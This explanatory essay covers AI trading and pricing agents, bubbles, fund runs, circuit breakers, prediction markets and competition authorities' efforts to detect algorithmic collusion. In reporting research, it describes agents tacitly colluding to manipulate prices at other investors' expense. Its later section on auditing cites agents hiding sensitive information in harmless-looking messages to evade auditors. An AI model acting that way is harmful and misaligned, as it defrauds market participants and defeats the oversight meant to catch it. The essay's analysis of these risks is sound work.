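The Korean case shows how a fund can follow a trend without any opinion about what the shares are worth. Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return on a group of shares. It has $100 million from investors and borrows another $100 million to hold $200 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, to $180 million, the fund has $80 million left after subtracting its debt. To keep its promise, it now needs to hold only $160 million of shares, so it sells $20 million of them. It would do this whether the fall had brought the price closer to the shares' value or further from it.

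### Agents that build a bubble together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), which presents work with Goldstein and Ji, describes trading agents that can plan, meaning they consider how today's trade will affect the prices at which they can trade later. These agents learned to push a price away from its value together and then reverse their trades together, at the expense of investors who buy after rises and sell after falls. In the three researchers' earlier simulations, informed Q-learners held back and moved the price too little.

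A simplified example, not from the paper, shows where the profit comes from. A share is worth $100. Buying one share raises the price by $1, and selling one lowers it by $1. Two speculators buy five shares each. Trend followers trade 1.5 shares in the same direction for each dollar the speculators move the price.

| Step | Trade | Price before and after | Average price paid or received |
|---|---|---|---|
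| 1 | Speculators buy 10 shares | $100 to $110 | $105.00 |
| 2 | Trend followers buy 15 shares | $110 to $125 | $117.50 |
| 3 | Speculators sell 10 shares | $125 to $115 | $120.00 |
| 4 | Trend followers sell 15 shares | $115 to $100 | $107.50 |

The speculators make $150, and the trend followers lose $150. If speculators buy x shares, and trend followers trade b shares for each dollar of movement, the profit is

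b × x²

Without trend followers b is zero, and the speculators would push the price up and down for nothing.

The price ends exactly where it started. The speculators knew the share's value all along, and the price fell because they were taking their profit. Someone who looked only at the chart would see an error that the market had corrected within four trades. The speculators can also do the reverse, by selling first, letting the trend followers sell, and buying back cheaply. Dou calls this a negative bubble, and on a chart it would look like a flash crash with a healthy recovery.

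Traders who know the share's value could spoil the plan by selling at $125. The model includes such arbitrageurs but limits how much they can trade, for reasons like those Shleifer and Vishny give.

The speculators also have reason to betray each other. In the example, if one sells her five shares first, she receives an average of $122.50 each, while the other receives $117.50. The larger the bubble, the more tempting it is to leave early. It is also difficult to punish a speculator for not going along with the plan if no large bubble forms. Dou reports that the agents nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the earlier Q-learners' price triggers. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that destabilised the market.

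This evidence comes entirely from theory and simulation. In slides hosted by the European Central Bank, Goldstein says that limited data make it hard to study such algorithms in real markets, and that early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases. The optimists can reasonably object that trend followers who lose every time would give up or run out of money. Some would, but a leveraged fund has to keep trading this way for as long as it exists, and new customers may replace those who leave.

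### Language models that ride bubbles

Language-model traders may also follow trends. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested fourteen models in a market where anyone could calculate the correct price. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, averaging 0.7, and cash earned 5% interest. A fixed payment at the end replaced later dividends, so the share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout.

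In most markets, 20 copies of one model traded for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. Each copy started with four shares and 100 units of cash. The average price across all the experiments rose above 14 early on and later fell back. Trading was heaviest near the peak, so prices did not correct faster when trading was heavier.

The errors behind that average varied widely between models. Based on the square root of the reported squared errors, the price typically missed the correct value of 14 by about 10.7 in markets of Llama 3.1 agents and 10.3 with GPT-4o Mini, but by only 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 and 0.03 with DeepSeek V3. The typical error was about 7 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.5 with the later Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These differences may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether language models form bubbles. All these models are now old, so their errors are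 a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

Mixing models reduced errors in some cases. A market with equal numbers of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini agents had much smaller errors than one with only GPT-4o Mini agents. In other mixtures, errors stayed about as large as in a market with only the less accurate model.

The agents' forecasts explain part of the rise. After a 10% increase in price, their forecasts were about 1.2% higher for the current round and about 6% higher for ten rounds later than they would otherwise have been. The agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. They also tended to sell shares that had gained in value, which should have slowed the rise but did not prevent it.

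Some agents seem to have known that the price was too high. Ouyang and Sui had DeepSeek score the agents' written plans from 0 to 1 for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it was 0.21 higher than at other times. The agents' notes also predicted their orders, which makes it more likely that the notes reflected their actual reasoning. This matters for the optimists' argument because a trader who sees a pricing error will not correct it if she expects to profit by making it larger first.

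But the rules made correction unusually difficult, because agents could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own. An agent that thought 25 was absurdly high could only sell the shares it held. Real markets that allow short selling should correct such a price more strongly, though only as far as traders' money allows.

Ouyang and Sui also found that telling agents to follow trends or ride the bubble made bubbles larger, while telling them to concentrate on the share's value made bubbles smaller. They suggest that regulators could require the second kind of instruction. This works well when everyone knows the share is worth 14, but in a real market agents have to estimate the value. If they all estimate it in the same way, their errors will still be correlated. Ouyang and Sui report that Cartea and colleagues (2026) found that more reasoning effort also reduced speculation but didn't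 eliminate it.

### Investors that run from a fund

Prices can also fall because investors want their money back. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied a fund whose investors can redeem their shares now, at their current value, or stay until the fund's investments pay off. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who stay. For each dollar invested now, staying pays

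(N − (1 + λ)W) / (N − W) × growth

where N is the number of investors, W is the number who redeem, and λ is the extra amount of assets the fund must sell to raise a dollar.

Suppose the fund has 100 investors with $1 each, 60 of whom are able to redeem. It must sell $1.25 of assets to raise each $1, and its remaining assets will grow by 20%. If nobody redeems, each investor ends up with $1.20, which is better than taking $1 now. But if 59 redeem and the sixtieth stays, she gets only about 77 cents. Each of the 60 therefore does best to copy the others, so either a full run or no run can be stable. In this example, that is true whenever growth is between zero and about 56%.

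In that middle range, Q-learners settled on a sharp cutoff in growth, all redeeming below it and all staying invested above it. Language-model investors split between redeeming and staying, because copies with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. This qualifies the monoculture argument, since using the same model does not guarantee the same decision. When each investor received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's prospects, the language models coordinated close to the point that theory predicts.

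Anand and colleagues then introduced a risk that the fund's investment would fail, while keeping its average return the same. According to the theory, this should have made no difference. The language models calculated the average and behaved as before, but the Q-learners redeemed too often, sometimes all together when staying would have been better for them. After losing money in a default, they rarely tried staying again, so they never learned that it paid on average. Dou and colleagues' traders gave up large orders in much the same way, because of over-pruning.

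A run of this kind could lower asset prices even if no investor had found anything wrong with the assets. The game does not include a market for the assets, so it can't show how soon outside buyers would bring prices back up. On this evidence, language models are the safer investors, but their withdrawals would make it harder for a fund manager to predict how much cash to keep.

### What a trading halt can reveal

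The Bank of England has grown more concerned about such agents. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten dealers' supply of quotes (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

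The two statements are compatible because the warning is mostly about the future. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's committee still sees only limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In an October survey of financial firms, 46% said they had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

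In June 2026 Breeden suggested possible safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker halts trading after a price has moved by a set amount, while a kill switch shuts down a particular trader or system. She proposed exploring these safeguards in the Bank's simulations, along with building public policy goals into agents' objectives. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes the speech as a signal that special AI regulation is necessary, but she said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

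A circuit breaker responds to the size of a price movement, whether or not the movement is a mistake. If explosions really had injured the president in 2013, the same 1% fall might have been too small. A halt does provide time, which would have helped in 2013 because people who knew the truth needed a few minutes to make it public.

The time a trading halt provides is less useful if the agents have all misread the same company report. They will probably read it the same way after the halt, and the price will reopen at the same wrong level unless someone with a different view has arrived. Q-learners that no longer try staying in a fund would also learn nothing from a pause.

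Halts can also make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and stopped it for the day if the market fell 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first week, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the rule. The regulator acknowledged that investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the limit was reached. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted individual shares and exchange-traded funds nearly 1,300 times. Dealers normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds, but this is hard when some of those shares have stopped trading.

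A kill switch for one kind of agent might reveal more than a general halt. If a price jumped by 10% when every agent built on a certain model stopped trading, that would be good evidence that those agents had been holding it down. Other evidence would still be needed to tell whether the agents or the remaining traders were right. And if the agents had been the main market makers, the jump might mean only that hardly anyone was left to quote a price, as happened to some American shares in May 2010.

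## What can check a price from outside the market?

An outcome outside traders' control can expose a mistake they all share, which a trading halt can't correct. For example, a contract settles, a company counts its cash, or a borrower fails to pay, whatever anybody believed beforehand. How much this helps depends on how soon the outcome arrives and how clearly it shows the price was wrong.

### Fast outcomes and slow ones

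Suppose AI traders all underrate a certain kind of event, so that contracts with a 60% chance of paying trade at 50 cents. The outcome of a single contract is almost no evidence of the error, because it could easily pay or fail at either probability. If the price were right, about 50 of every 100 contracts would pay, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. On average 60 will actually pay, two standard errors too many. The chance of 60 or more paying by luck alone is less than one in 30. A busy prediction market can settle 100 such contracts within days.

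Smaller errors take many more contracts to detect. If the true chance were 52%, it would take about 2,500 contracts to reach two standard errors. The outcomes also have to be reasonably independent, and a hundred contracts that all depend on one election are not. By the averaging formula used earlier for traders' errors, a correlation of just 0.1 between outcomes raises the standard error from 5 contracts to 16.5, so a surplus of ten could easily be due to chance.

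Rare events are far harder to check. Suppose traders put the risk of some disaster at 1% a year when it is really 3%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.99^10 = 0.904 if the risk is 1% and 0.97^10 = 0.737 if it is 3%, so a quiet decade is only 1.23 times as likely at 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible would then give the wrong one a 55% probability. Even a century might not settle it. A 1% risk implies about one disaster in that time and a 3% risk about three, but a 1% risk would still produce three or more 8% of the time.

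Until the disaster happens, the mistake looks like skill. An agent that insures people against the disaster for $1 a year per $100 of cover charges a third of what the risk is worth, but in 74% of decades it collects $10 and pays out nothing. An owner who keeps the agents with the best records would keep this one. The optimists are right that bad traders eventually lose money, but this agent's losses could take longer to appear than most firms keep a piece of software.

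Pooling many similar risks can shorten the wait for evidence that a price is wrong. A lender with 500 borrowers who default independently would expect 5 defaults a year at a 1% risk and 15 at a 3% risk, so one year would be enough to tell these apart. But borrowers often default together in a recession, so the lender has to wait for a recession to check its estimate.

Company reports arrive every quarter, but each shows only a small part of what a share price depends on. Suppose investors want a 10% return from a company that will pay out $1 a share next year. If they expect payouts to grow by 5% a year forever, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = $20. If growth will really be 4%, the share is worth only $16.67, but the second year's payout will be $1.04 instead of $1.05. If growth also typically varies by 10 percentage points from year to year, it would take 400 years of payouts to tell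 the two average growth rates apart at two standard errors. Other evidence will arrive sooner, but traders have to interpret it, and those using similar models may interpret it in the same way. Reports are much better at exposing mistakes about cash that a company should already have.

A long wait for settlement also makes correcting an error less attractive. A trader who knows that a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying $1 expects a 20% gain. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, the trade isn't worth making when settlement is more than about three years and nine months away.

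### Markets with clear settlement

Kalshi, a federally regulated American prediction exchange, offers contracts on inflation, unemployment and interest rates that settle on official figures or announcements. Together, the contract prices imply a probability for each range of outcomes. If "above 4%" trades at 40 cents and "above 4.25%" at 22 cents, traders put an 18% chance on a rate between the two.

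*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares these forecasts with Bloomberg's survey of professional forecasters on the day of each release. The table gives the average size of the forecast errors in percentage points.

| Official figure | Bloomberg survey | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
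| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

Kalshi was never significantly worse than the survey. Its advantage on headline inflation is modest, and for the median it is significant only at the 10% level. There has been one release a month since 2022, so the comparison covers only a few dozen outcomes. Traders can also read the survey before they trade, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm that either is right, and the check comes from the official figure.

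Kalshi did better still on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The day before each meeting, the outcome it rated most likely was always correct. Futures contracts on the same interest rate were wrong once, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards the larger of two possible cuts. However, traders may influence these decisions. Diercks and colleagues note that central bank decisions depend heavily on market expectations, so a central bank that dislikes surprising markets will often do what traders expect. The inflation results are better evidence, because traders can't change the previous month's prices.

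The paper also tested whether outcomes matched the probabilities implied by prices. They roughly did for core inflation and interest rates. For headline inflation and unemployment, low figures came up slightly more often than prices implied, so the prices had overstated the odds of bad news. This may not be a mistake, because a person may knowingly pay 12 cents for a contract with a 10% chance of paying $1 if it pays when high inflation is hurting her. Outcomes show that prices differed from the probabilities, but not whether traders misjudged the probabilities or were paying for insurance.

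### An error that lasted 60 days

Prices can be accurate on average even if traders are slow to correct individual errors. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) deliberately introduced errors in an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, where users traded a platform currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, the researchers chose at random whether to bet "yes" until the price rose by five percentage points, bet "no" until it fell by five, or do nothing. The bets contained no information about the events, so traders who judged for themselves had a reason to reverse the price changes.

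The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups, which narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Traders corrected some of the error, mostly in the first week. In the researchers' model, the correction is incomplete partly because people take the price itself as evidence. Someone who sees 45% where she would have seen 40% raises her own estimate a little, and then has less reason to bet against the price.

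An outside estimate seems to help. About 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and in those markets the gap closed by 47% in a week, compared with 23% in the other markets. That difference is significant only at the 10% level, and questions popular enough to appear on both sites may differ in other ways. The outside estimate would presumably help less if the same language models supplied forecasts to both sites.

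Settlement removes any remaining error, because the price then goes to zero or one regardless of earlier bets. The experiment can't show this statistically, because only 46 markets had settled after 60 days and the estimated gap among them has a standard error of 18 points.

Most of these markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet, and busier markets corrected more. In a follow-up with 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, the gap shrank, perhaps faster than before, but remained six days later. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that an error of the same size could last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and other traders would take such an expensive bet more seriously.

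Manifold's prices looked accurate overall, since about 40% of markets priced near 40% resolved "yes". Lasting errors of five points in both directions could still produce that result. If half the contracts at 40 cents should be at 35 and half at 45, 40% of them will still pay. Counting settled contracts exposes an error only if most of those counted are wrong in the same direction. To find an error that AI traders share, an investigator would have to guess what triggers it, such as cheerful wording in company announcements, and separately count the contracts where that trigger is present.

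Language models may be less easily misled by a price when they have facts of their own. Galanis started his markets at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to imitate manipulation. On average, the starting price had no detectable effect on accuracy, though it did matter in the Very Hard structure.

### Two algorithms and a book about flies

Posted prices never settle, so somebody has to look at them and judge.

In April 2011 a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he found the cause by checking the page every day.

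One seller, profnath, set its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's guess is that profnath wanted to be just the cheapest, while bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. Each rule makes some sense alone. Together they multiplied the price every day by

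0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

At almost 27% a day, a price doubles in about three days. Bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57 when Eisen first saw the pattern clearly, and eight more rounds took it to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. It later returned to $134.97, and climbing from there to the same peak at the same rate would take 51 days. If bordeebook's multiplier had been 1.001, the product of the two sellers' multipliers would have been slightly below one, and both prices would have drifted down.

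On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the error, but Eisen says only that somebody noticed it. The first person known to have spotted it was a customer who knew roughly what a textbook costs. The prices of used copies on the same page were an independent sign of the error, but the two algorithms appear to have responded only to each other's prices.

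Customers could recognise this error because the price was absurd. Nobody would have written about a book priced at $40 instead of $32. The language-model sellers overcharged by about the same proportion when they set prices of 1.80 in a market with a competitive price of 1.47, and a shopper who saw only their two prices would have had no reason to object.

### Estimating a price without collusion

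Courts face this problem when they award damages for price-fixing. They need a but-for price, an estimate of what customers would have paid without the collusion. If sellers charged $12 and the but-for price is $10, the overcharge is $2, or 20%, and the damages are $2 for each unit sold.

Economists usually estimate the but-for price from what similar sellers charged without colluding, or from what the same sellers charged before the collusion began. The study of German petrol stations could use both comparisons because many stations had not yet adopted pricing software.

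The comparison gets worse as adoption spreads. Suppose the competitive price is $10, algorithms that have stopped competing charge $12, and 40% of the supposedly clean sellers actually use such algorithms. The average comparison price is then $10.80, and the measured overcharge falls from $2 to $1.20. In general

measured overcharge = true overcharge × (1 − a)

where a is the share of comparison sellers that charge the collusive price. When all of them do, the measured overcharge is zero, and the statistics look exactly as they would in a competitive market.

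Sellers without the software can also distort the comparison, because they can raise their own prices without losing many customers when their rivals charge more. If the remaining 60% in the example charge $10.50 for this reason, the measured overcharge falls again, to 90 cents. The last sellers to adopt the software are probably unusual too, perhaps because they are very small or sell in remote places.

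Comparing a price with past prices avoids these problems but creates others. As the competitive period gets further away, wages, products and customers change. A product that algorithms have priced from the start has no competitive period to compare with.

Cost data remain available as pricing software spreads, so they are an obvious alternative, but an economist using them must still estimate the competitive markup. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller with a cost of 1.00 would charge 1.47 under competition, given how different the two products are. An economist who knew the cost exactly but put that difference at 0.40 instead of the correct 0.25 would calculate a competitive price of about 1.68. An overcharge of 33 cents on a price of 1.80 would then look like 12 cents. She could avoid most of this error with good data on how customers respond to prices, but prices would need to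 have varied enough to show that response.

### What competition authorities can do

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has begun to look for high prices that no customer or rival has exposed. In a March 2026 blog post, *AI and collusion*, the CMA says it screens markets for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older tools. It uses these methods to support legal and economic analysis, not to replace it. This caution seems wise, because a screen trained on prices from a market where sellers had already stopped competing would treat those prices as normal.

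The CMA also notes that it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without showing that firms reached any understanding, open or tacit. That could cover algorithms like the ones Calvano and colleagues studied, which never communicated with each other. The CMA would still have to show that competition was working badly, which requires some estimate of how prices would otherwise have behaved.

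Actual cases have mostly concerned people or companies sharing information they should have kept private. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used software to carry out the agreement. In late February 2026 it opened an investigation into three hotel chains and the provider of a data analytics tool. According to Perkins Coie's *Recent Algorithmic Pricing Developments*, a law firm's summary, the CMA suspects that the chains exchanged competitively sensitive information through the tool. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports that the European Commission is conducting several investigations of algorithmic pricing. Contracts and data transfers can prove that firms shared information even if nobody knows the competitive price, but they are little help against algorithms that react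 only to public prices.

Testing the software directly would be more informative. Osborne Clarke's *Competition, antitrust and trade* reports that the CMA could acquire a power to request demonstrations of algorithms. With that power, it could repeat Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut in a copy of the market. The Competition Law Association's *When Codes Collude*, the notes of a June 2026 panel, reports that a CMA official suggested the authority's ability to look inside an algorithm may be improving.

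Testing one firm's software alone could mislead an inspector, however. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were much lower when a language model faced a simple algorithm that had stopped learning than when it faced a copy of itself. An inspector who tested the model only against the simple algorithm would have concluded that it was nearly harmless. She would also need the rivals' software and each firm's instructions and data, and would have to repeat the test when any of these changed.

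The CMA warns businesses that a traditional audit may not be enough for language models, and suggests testing how their systems respond to different prompts. Auditors also cannot necessarily rely on reading the agents' messages. The CMA cites work by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

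### Simulated markets

Financial authorities are more interested in how trading agents would behave together under stress, which they can't safely test in a real market. The Bank of England is therefore simulating how agents might herd. It described this work in an April 2026 letter, in which it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of financial firms, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. Risk.net's *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* describes a permanent team of roughly six to ten people who will start with agent-based models, which simulate how different kinds of participants affect one another.

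In a simulation, the researcher sets each asset's true value, so she can measure mispricing exactly without waiting for a borrower to default. She can also rerun the same bad trading day with agents built on one model, then on five, to see how much the variety of models matters. That comparison would test Breeden's warning, which The Next Web (2026) summarises as a fear that agents will act identically, not irrationally.

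The results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated agents behave like the real ones. Ouyang and Sui found very different pricing errors in older and newer versions of the same model, so a simulation can go out of date as soon as firms upgrade their software. A supervisor could ask firms for the agents they actually use, with their instructions and trading limits. Even then, she would have to choose the events the agents face, and she might not think of the one they would all misread.
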